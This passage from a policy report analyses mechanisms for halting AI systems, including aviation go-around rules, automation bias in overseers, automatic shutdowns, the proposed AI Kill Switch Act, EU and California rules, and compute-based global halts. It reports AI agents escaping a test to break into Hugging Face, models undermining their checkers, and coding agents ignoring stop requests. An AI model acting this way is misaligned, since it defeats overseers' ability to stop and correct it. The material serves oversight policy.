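The two models agreed on what had stopped the system for about 80 per cent of incidents. They agreed on whether a stop was feasible for only 60 per cent. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second, although scores on this measure tend to look too low when most cases fall into one category. The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the answer in five.

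The finding about legal authority is the least secure. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If those cases were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80 per cent to 41 per cent. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice.

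Some cases attributed to missing legal authority may also reflect an unwillingness to stop. The models often disagreed about operators that could have shut down their own systems but had no legal duty to do so. Perez's rules allowed such cases to be classified either as available stops or as gaps in the law. In this report's terms, these operators had the power to stop and didn't use it, so the number of unused stops could be well above 340, although Perez included many of the doubtful cases in that count.

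### Pilots who land anyway

Airline pilots have a clearer duty to stop than most AI developers do. An approach to a runway is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, flying too fast or sinking too quickly at a set height. Airline policies then call for a go-around, in which the pilot abandons the landing, climbs and tries again. About 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and pilots go around on only about 3 per cent of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

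The foundation studied 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft veers off or overruns the runway, and found that a decision to go around could have prevented 83 per cent of them, according to Aviation Week's *Checklist*.

These pilots have the authority to stop, a well-understood way to do it and written rules for when to do it. They probably continue because doing so nearly always ends in a safe landing. Each safe landing from an unstable approach gives the crew reason to think the limits are stricter than they need to be. A go-around also takes extra time and fuel, and it carries risks, partly because airline pilots rarely perform one.

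One proposed remedy is to relax the rule. William Curtis, who co-chaired the foundation's project, told Premium on Safety (2020) that a pilot slightly outside the limits could continue if she reasonably expected to be back within them at the next check. The change is meant to get pilots to obey the rule more often by making it seem sensible to them. AI developers may also be more likely to follow rules they find sensible. If a trigger fires over trivial matters, staff will learn to ignore it, and they may do so when the matter isn't trivial. But the relaxed rule also leaves more to the judgement of a pilot who wants to land. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a similar weakness, since staff who want a run to continue may be too quick to conclude that an alarm is false.

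Many accidents would still happen even if pilots always obeyed the go-around rule. According to Aviation Week, just over half of the landing excursions followed an approach that was fully stable until the landing itself. Under the rule, those pilots had no reason to go around at the earlier check. They would have had to recognise the problem in the last few seconds, when there is little time to decide.

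### Overseers who stop paying attention

The overseer of an AI system may spend most of her day watching it do nothing wrong, whereas a pilot on an approach is busy flying the aircraft. Perez describes research on human oversight which found that people in the overseer's position tend to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Researchers call this automation bias, although some people instead override a machine that is right. Attention also fades when a process rarely needs intervention. As a system becomes more reliable, its overseer therefore gets less practice and has less reason to concentrate, and she may be least alert when it fails.

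In tests run by AI developers, models tried to undermine the people checking their work. Perez reports that the models succeeded as much because these people became inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilful.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require someone to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which governments often assume an official can do. Green concludes that people can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier to adopt flawed systems by offering a safeguard that doesn't work. Perez adds that such policies can shift the blame onto an overseer who had little real control.

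Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead. His evidence comes from government decisions, where an official typically reviews one case after another. An overseer might respond better to an obvious emergency, such as a runaway agent, than to another routine case, but emergencies are rare, so she would also have had less practice. Airlines and chemical plants use drills to find out how staff respond, and an AI developer could do the same. Policymakers have been slow to ask for evidence that human oversight works. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human reviewer as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

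### Automatic stops and false alarms

Automatic shutdown systems don't depend on a person who may be bored or worried about their career. Chemical plants have used them for decades. Sensors measure conditions such as pressure, and if a reading crosses a threshold, a controller operates valves that bring the plant to a safe state. Engineers commonly design these systems so that a loss of power also brings the plant to a safe state.

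An automatic stop removes the need for courage in the moment, but somebody still has to choose the threshold beforehand and resist pressure to raise it. It also needs a measurable sign of danger. Pressure in a tank is a fairly good one, but an AI agent may drift outside its task through a series of steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a 2026 study in which a simple monitor caught about 95 per cent of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If that result holds up outside the study, a program could stop an agent before it left its task.

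Rare dangers make false alarms hard to avoid, as an invented example shows. Suppose that agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor catches 99 per cent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags only one harmless task in a thousand. It raises about 110 alarms a day, and about 100 of them are false. If *p* is the chance that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that a justified stop prevents and *C* the cost of a needless one, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile when

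*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Here *p* is about 0.09, so stopping is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent is at least ten times the harm done by a needless stop. A break-in at another company probably meets that threshold if a needless stop only makes an engineer restart a task. But a monitor that switched off a hospital's system a hundred times a day would be intolerable.

If people review the alarms instead, they see ten false ones for every real one and come to expect each alarm to be false. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure. Staff blamed a common, long-standing problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

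Fear of needless stops can also lead people to hide the switch. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about the stop buttons on its escalators because pranksters might press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled him. In February 2026, riders in Somerville, near Boston, walked past a man trapped in a station escalator for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and he later died. The transit authority there then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that people are more willing to stop a machine once someone has told them they may.

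Attackers can also target the automatic stop itself. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers responsible for safe shutdown. They found it only because the malware had accidentally shut the plant down.

Automatic stops suit activities that can be interrupted with little loss. A training run often qualifies because developers can resume it from a checkpoint. Automatic stops need more care when a system is controlling equipment or treating patients.

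### When stopping is itself dangerous

A running chemical plant holds heat, pressure and reactive material in balance. If operators simply cut the power, they may cause the explosion or leak they were trying to prevent. They have to follow written procedures to shut the plant down in a set order, until it can safely be left alone. Standards for industrial machinery similarly distinguish between a stop that removes the power at once and one that brings the machine to rest under control before removing the power.

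A train that stops on an open line endangers the one behind it. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway therefore required the guard to go back along the track and place small explosive charges a quarter of a mile, half a mile and at least three-quarters of a mile behind his train. The wheels of a following train would set them off, and its driver then had to stop. If the driver received no further signal, he had to assume there was danger.

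Modern passenger alarms often let the driver choose where to stop. If someone pulls the alarm between stations, the train can carry on to the next platform, where people can get off safely. But passengers who get no answer may assume that the alarm has failed. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, a carriage filled with smoke and people pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told the passengers so. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about 13 of them climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track.

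A parked train can depend on a running locomotive to keep its brakes on. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also relied on its air brakes. That night a fire broke out in the lead locomotive. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. No locomotive was then running to supply the air brakes, and they slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

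### Agents with unfinished work

Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can also do harm. Suppose an airline's agent has cancelled 300 passengers' flights because of a storm but rebooked only 120 of the passengers when an overseer stops it. The other 180 have no flight, and they would have been better off if the overseer had stopped the agent before it began or after it finished. The stop may also delay other software that needs the agent's results.

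She may not have stopped everything. Perez lists six places where people can interrupt an agent, including the model, the tools it uses, the computers it runs on and their power supply. If the developer stops the model from producing output, other systems may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If the airline withdraws one tool, the program running the agent may try another. Cutting the power may destroy records that investigators need, and it doesn't reverse messages and payments already sent.

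In an orderly shutdown, the agent would take no new tasks, finish or reverse the ones it has begun, cancel anything it has scheduled, and only then lose its access. But the agent would be doing much of this work itself. Operators can safely take an hour to bring a chemical reaction under control because it has no plans, whereas an agent being stopped for misbehaving could use the hour to do more damage. The overseer then has to choose between an abrupt stop that strands 180 passengers and an orderly one that relies on a system she no longer trusts.

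Designers can make that choice easier in advance. They can write a separate, simple program to complete or reverse unfinished bookings, so that the agent plays no part in its own shutdown. They can also delay when an action becomes final, which Perez recommends where the potential harm justifies the wait. A bank could hold an agent's transfers for an hour before settling them, and a storage system could keep deleted files recoverable for a month. A stop that comes a few minutes late may then still prevent lasting harm. Ligatti and colleagues' edit automaton similarly withholds an agent's actions until it can release them together.

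Few organisations seem ready even for an abrupt shutdown. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has some interest in reporting an alarming figure.

### Services that people depend on

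On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. The company considered GPT-5 a more capable replacement, but many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some described losing it as losing a friend. Users protested so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days.

OpenAI gave in to its users over GPT-4o, a model it had chosen to retire, even though they could switch to another in seconds. It might have held firm if it had withdrawn the model in an emergency. But an official who withdrew a popular model over a danger that most users had never noticed could expect at least as much anger. Clark worries about agents that make themselves indispensable so that people will hesitate to stop them, but people can also come to depend on a model that does not try to make itself indispensable.

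If a model suddenly becomes unavailable, businesses that rely on it could see work stop overnight, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio told ITPro. He advises companies to avoid relying on a single provider and to look for alternative models. That would have helped a company that lost Fable 5 in June 2026, but it would not help if an overseer blocked all the leading models because of a danger they shared.

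Perez therefore wants essential services to be able to run without AI. He would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum of service during an interruption, enough to assess patients, authorise payments or keep the water running. He also recommends that institutions keep offline copies of essential records and regularly practise restoring them. In terms of the veto model, these preparations improve the default outcome, so the overseer loses less by blocking.

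Someone has to prepare a fallback before it is needed. A hospital has to decide which services it can't do without, write procedures for providing them by hand, and have staff practice those procedures often enough to remember them. That costs money every year, and in most years it will look like waste. A go-around depends on similar work, because someone has to chart a route for the climb and load fuel for another attempt before the pilot needs them. The low rate of go-arounds shows that people don't always use a prepared fallback, but without one a pilot would have far stronger reasons to land.

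An overseer who can only refuse can still get a hospital to prepare a fallback, even though she cannot build one herself. She can refuse to let the hospital start relying on an AI system until its staff have run a ward without it for a day, and leave the hospital to decide how to meet that condition. She has to set the condition before the hospital dismisses the people who know the old procedures. After that, enforcing her refusal would cause the disruption that the fallback was meant to prevent.

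## Who may order a stop under laws and company rules

A regulator can refuse something only if the law gives her the power to do so. Perez blamed missing legal authority for many of the incidents that nobody stopped. Perez also surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. That count is a poor guide to how many systems the seven cover, since a single EU law can bind thousands of companies and a voluntary framework binds none. In the United States, Congress has passed no law on stopping AI systems, and Perez finds that state AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose things but give no one the power to halt a system.

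### Europe, Korea and the US executive order

The EU's AI Act counts software for screening job applicants and assessing people's credit among its high-risk systems. Article 14(4)(e) requires makers to design these systems so that the person overseeing one can halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Article 26(5) requires whoever uses a system to stop in some cases. For example, if a bank has reason to think that its credit software endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities. Neither article applies yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

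The words "safe state" address the third condition, an acceptable default outcome, in a small way, because a stop that leaves the system dangerous would not comply. But Perez complains that the Act rarely settles hard questions such as what counts as a safe state or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Neither article sets a condition for switching the system back on.

The European Commission has a different power over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 93 it can request that a company restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also do more than stop a model. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a large-scale risk, it can request measures to reduce that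 risk, and it can make any remedy the company offers during talks binding.

These rules cover what companies sell or use in Europe. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could take a finished model away from European customers but could hardly halt the training of the next one.

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which Perez also cites, lets ministries and local governments ask a developer or operator for an "emergency shutdown" of an AI service when this is needed to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The company must comply unless it has a justifiable reason not to. The trigger is much narrower than the EU's. It wouldn't cover a fraud that emptied thousands of bank accounts or the theft of a model's weights, however much harm the thief might do later.

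In the United States, Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 recognises the risks of frontier models and agents but doesn't say who may order them halted. Its closest provision tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after the damage. Perez notes that the order supplied no legal basis for suspending Fable 5 later that month. Officials used export controls instead.

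### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), now before Congress, would give a federal department an express power to stop AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers a company if it runs an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop at US cloud prices, offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill leaves out a company's newest model, usually its most capable, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The Department of Homeland Security could correct this when it updates the definitions of covered companies and technologies, which the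 bill requires it to do every year.

The department would have to write rules requiring these companies to keep the ability to stop a model producing output, cut off users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down. It would also have to *consider* requiring a graduated set of responses:

- slowing the system, or reducing its computing power;
- disabling a particular capability;
- suspending the system;
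- shutting it down;
- moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The last of these would do most for the default outcome, but the bill doesn't require it. The department could consider it, decide that it costs too much and leave it out. The timetable is also odd, because the binding rules are due 90 days after the bill becomes law, while the department's voluntary standards on how to shut a system down are due after 180.

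The emergency power applies once the department determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. It must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An incident qualifies if unintended conduct by the system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Even without damage, an incident qualifies if a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions or abilities from a monitoring system, or obtains its own weights without permission. These triggers help with the second condition, timely recognition, because they let the department act on a warning sign. But somebody has to notice the sign, which won't happen if the system hides its actions well enough.

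According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the developer would carry out a stop order itself, and officials would have no switch or direct access to its servers. The developer would also preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by inspection or audit.

The bill doesn't mention training. An order to stop a model from producing output would probably apply to a company's internal use of a released model, but the bill doesn't cover models still in training, because they aren't yet offered to anyone. A company could therefore obey an order to shut down its current model and keep training the next one.

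The bill also doesn't specify when a shutdown ends or what conditions a company could meet to get its model back. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied and the model stays off, just as silence kept Fable 5 off after the Commerce Department's letter. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

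The emergency power is also worded more broadly than the bill's title suggests. The department may order "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which "may include" the forms of stopping listed earlier in the bill, so the list isn't exhaustive. An official could argue that retraining the model is a proportionate action, and a court would have to decide whether a kill switch law allows the government to order repairs.

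Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. The maximum fine would ruin a company just above the revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day. But a company earning $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so it would lose less by paying the maximum fine than by shutting down. The bill partly provides for this by also letting the department ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

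### Whether the bill covers the Hugging Face breach

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two features of the bill's text that might have kept it from covering that breach.

A covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during a test. The exclusion arguably stopped applying once the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were still working on the task they were given in the test.

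The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it would not cover the model mainly responsible, an internal research model that OpenAI had not released. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, had gone on general release on 9 July. But it had no revenue in 2025, so the bill would not cover it either, unless all of OpenAI's models count as one technology.

So Broadband Breakfast is right about the research model, and probably about the breach as a whole. The department could cover unreleased models by changing its definitions, but it could not remove the testing exclusion, because the bill gives it no power to redefine a covered incident. Only Congress could remove it, which matters a good deal after a year in which both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outsiders during evaluations.

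The bill fits this breach badly because its drafters can't have had it in mind. The sponsors' copy is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose. Developers test models by provoking them into sabotage and concealment, and they would have a reason to test less if every time they succeeded in the laboratory counted as an incident. A narrower exclusion could serve that purpose, such as one that ended as soon as a system reached computers outside the test.

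Even without these gaps in the bill, an order would have come too late to stop the breach and could only have kept the models off afterwards. Hugging Face had ended the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and the bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident.

On the public facts, the bill would not have authorised the suspension of Fable 5. Officials suspended it to prevent harm, and the bill would have let them act only after an incident had occurred. Yet the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), says that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the problem of Fable 5, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

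### The dispute over the bill

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against it in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. But he thinks the government is very unlikely to use such a law fast enough to deal with a cyber intrusion, and that it is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". The July breach supports his point about speed, since it was over before anybody in government could have given an order. The government would have more time to act if a system kept misbehaving for weeks.

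His worry about misuse is harder to judge, because it depends on what officials can already do. In June they took two models off the market with a letter that gave no details and no end date. The bill would give companies much more protection than Anthropic had, because officials would have to make a finding, consult two other officials, keep the order proportionate, report to Congress and defend themselves in court. However, the bill leaves the export route open, so an official who wanted to punish a company could still use it.

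The triggers also leave room for abuse. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case, outside testing, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Coding agents that kept working after a stop request, as some did in the trials by Biyani and colleagues, might count as interfering with a shutdown. An official looking for a pretext could probably find one at any leading company. Yet the same definitions may miss the most serious breach of the year. Both problems come from describing misbehaviour in general terms and then excluding all tests.

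Thierer also expects regulation to produce "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. Green made a similar complaint about human oversight policies. The bill could have this effect because it requires a company to be able to shut a system down but doesn't expressly require it to test that ability. But competition had not led OpenAI to build a reliable switch either. In September 2026 its automatic stop failed, and staff had to end the run by hand. A minimum standard that required drills would have been useful there.

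An attacker who forged a shutdown order or broke into the system that carries it out could take down a service that hospitals and banks rely on. This risk is a reason to verify orders carefully and spread control of the switch among several people, although every extra check slows a legitimate stop. The bill avoids the worst version of the risk, which would be a single government switch for every company's systems. Most of the risk already exists, because companies that run their own models need a way to turn them off whatever Congress does.

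The sponsors answer that control makes people willing to use a technology. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". Businesses do seem more likely to trust an agent they can halt. That supports having a switch, which companies already have a commercial reason to build, but it doesn't show that Homeland Security should be able to order its use. The sponsors also report that 86 per cent of voters support requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that doesn't mean those voters support a cabinet secretary's right to order a shutdown.

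A better argument is that a company may be unwilling to stop. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system that is out of control, or gives the government emergency authority to make them do it. In 2026 the companies mostly did stop when something went wrong, but a law would cover the cases where one doesn't.

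Klaassen and Frazier ask who would pull such a switch, what it would shut off and when. The bill is clear only about who would pull it.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, where his party will control the House.

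### California's proposal

California nearly enacted a shutdown law in 2024, two years before Congress considered one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to be able to shut their models down fully. The next year he signed Senate Bill 53, a transparency law that requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that stopped short of regulatory control.

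Governor Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch in September 2026, after the summer's break-ins. The opening of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions agents that had worked together to defeat their developers' security. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. It did not impose a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

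Their report met the deadline, and Newsom presented it two days later. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the proposal would let state officials halt a model at once, using the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the developer would be first responsible for containing a problem, under a protocol worked out with the cloud companies whose machines it uses. Independent specialists would regularly test whether a model could resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere.

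| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Department of Homeland Security | State officials, if the company can't or won't act |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Strong evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
| Training | Not mentioned | Companies' protocols must include halting it |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 if a catastrophe is imminent |
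| During a challenge | Order stays in force | Order stays in force unless a court suspends it |
| When the order ends | Not stated | Once the imminent danger has passed |

California's trigger is better suited to preventing harm, because officials wouldn't have to wait for an incident. But it is harder for them to use, because somebody has to show that a catastrophe is imminent, and the June dispute over Fable 5 showed how much a government and a developer can disagree about the same evidence. The report therefore recommends that licensed auditors examine models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. A regulator would have needed roughly this right to inspect during OpenAI's pauses.

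Auditors have their own reasons to be lenient with a developer. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that they are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, so the companies will keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would remove part of that pressure.

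The state would also lift a shutdown once the immediate danger had passed. Unlike a proper resumption condition, this rule doesn't say what the developer must show or who decides. Still, a company could go to a judge and argue that the danger was over.

The most unusual recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a power to cap the development and use of this technique. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their research, and officials could restrict it. A cap would only slow the work, but unlike the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU's power over models, it would apply inside the company, long before anyone released the result.

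Al Bayan reports that the authors admit the state would struggle to disable models already running on independent servers elsewhere.

Congress could also limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The list doesn't include emergency shutdowns, but a state that couldn't demand audits or reports would seldom have the evidence to justify ordering one. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but she had not published the wording as of late November.

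California's recommendations aren't binding until legislators act on them. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January.

### What companies have promised

No US law lets officials halt a training run, so the rules that come closest are ones the developers wrote for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. Because it covered training as well as release, the promise was broader than almost any law. But each company set its own levels and judged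 whether it had reached them, and nobody else could enforce the promise.

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified which safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

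That promise includes a condition for resuming work, and OpenAI both writes the standard and decides whether it has met it. With Astra in August 2026, the company slowed development, built safeguards and then released the model. The commitment gave staff a published reason to hold back expensive work, but outsiders could not tell from it whether the safeguards were good enough. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection.

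In September 2024, OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, with authority to delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. A year later, while restructuring, the company assured the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

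This is stronger than an ordinary company policy, because two state officials can hold OpenAI to it. The committee can also demand particular measures, so its power goes beyond stopping. But its veto concerns releases. The trouble in July and September 2026 came from models in testing and training, so a committee that waited for a release request would have had nothing to refuse. The committee also relies largely on the company for evidence. Since the restructuring it has belonged to the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, and its chair attends the company's board only as an observer, which gives him some distance from the business. Whether the committee would refuse a release falls under the fifth condition, and outsiders have little evidence to judge this by because the committee deliberates in private.

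In a policy adopted in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. It dropped that pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports, which give outsiders more information about the company's work but don't commit it to stop.

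The company has still held back work since then, most notably when it put off pretraining its next model in November, so the old pledge was not the only thing that could make it stop. But without the pledge, staff, customers and journalists no longer have that commitment to hold the company to when stopping is expensive.

Anthropic's reason for the change is a serious one, because a careful developer that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But if every leading developer will pause only when it is well ahead, at most one of them can meet that condition at a time, and in a close race none of them can.

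## Halting all developers through computing power and treaties

A country that stops alone, like a company that does so, leaves its rivals free to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These are rough guesses, and it is unclear how far today's best models are from superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

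A short halt for repairs, like OpenAI's in September, can still work because the company only needs to fix its own systems. But a halt by one company can't ensure that nobody builds a certain kind of system.

### Why a general halt acts on chips

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single button can turn off AI, because powerful systems run across many computers. Proposals for a general halt therefore focus on chips, which every leading developer needs and can't easily hide, and which are harder to copy than algorithms or data.

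*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that only a few firms make advanced AI chips, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes one of the key machines they use. In 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips for months. Each chip uses about as much power as an average American home, so satellites can spot the data centres and their power lines. A government could put 10,000 chips inside a mountain and run them on diesel, but it would need about one tanker of fuel a day.

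Small clusters are much harder to find. The longer 2025 version of *An International Agreement* suggests that intelligence services could probably locate 10,000 chips in one place, might or might not find 1,000, and would struggle to find fewer than 100.

A limit on computing power also helps people recognize danger in time. Nobody can reliably predict what a training run will produce, but a developer can estimate beforehand how many arithmetic operations it will take. That number is only a crude measure of danger, so a limit will ban some harmless runs and may allow some dangerous ones.

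### Building the capacity to halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes the ability to halt AI development from the decision to halt it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. They call the ability an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world stop AI development on demand. A "Halt" is a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems, lasting until researchers have good reason to think that work can safely resume.

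They want both, but argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want the ability to call one. That seems right, but the ability is risky even if nobody ever uses it to call a halt, because a government that can find and switch off every large cluster could also use that power against its critics. Building it also takes much more than the power to stop, since somebody has to track the chips, train the inspectors and write the rules years ahead.

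*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the measures such a halt might involve and grades how ready the technology is. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, and "low" means that no working prototype exists. The table shows some of the measures, their grades and the activity each would restrict.

| Measure | Activity it restricts | Readiness |
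|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres | Training and running models, by making limits on either enforceable | High |
| Closing chip factories | Future training and running of models, by limiting supply | High |
| Setting a limit on computing power per training run | Training | High |
| Making chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Training | Medium |
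| Building controls into chips | Training or running models | Low |
| Securing weights against theft | Running and retraining by outsiders | Medium |
| Limiting the publication of weights | Running and retraining by outsiders | High |
| Banning work on more efficient algorithms | Research | Medium |
| Tracking leading researchers | Research | High |

The grades cover only the technology. Governments could start tracking researchers tomorrow, but many people would reasonably object.

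The measures needed depend on when the halt begins. If a dangerous model already exists, limiting training is too late, and governments have to control who runs the model, which takes much more intrusive monitoring. Barnett and colleagues found that most of the plans they examined rely at least partly on measures with low readiness. One of the simpler plans is to stop making new AI chips. Rival states could check compliance with satellite images and electricity readings, but developers would keep the chips they already have.

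### Two designs for a general halt

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide limit on computing power, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Two more detailed designs followed in 2025. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine hardware controls, tracking of chips from factory to user, and legal limits on production and export. MIRI's draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states.

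| | Compute Pause Button | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on a training run | Gives 10²⁵ operations as an example from regulatory proposals | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, and prior approval above 10²² |
| Keeping the limit current | Expert panel, guided by tests of what newer models can do with less computing power | Technical body revises it, and the treaty also restricts research |
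| Verification | Chip registry, checks on buyers, audits of supply chains and usage records | On-site inspectors, monitored data centres, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers |
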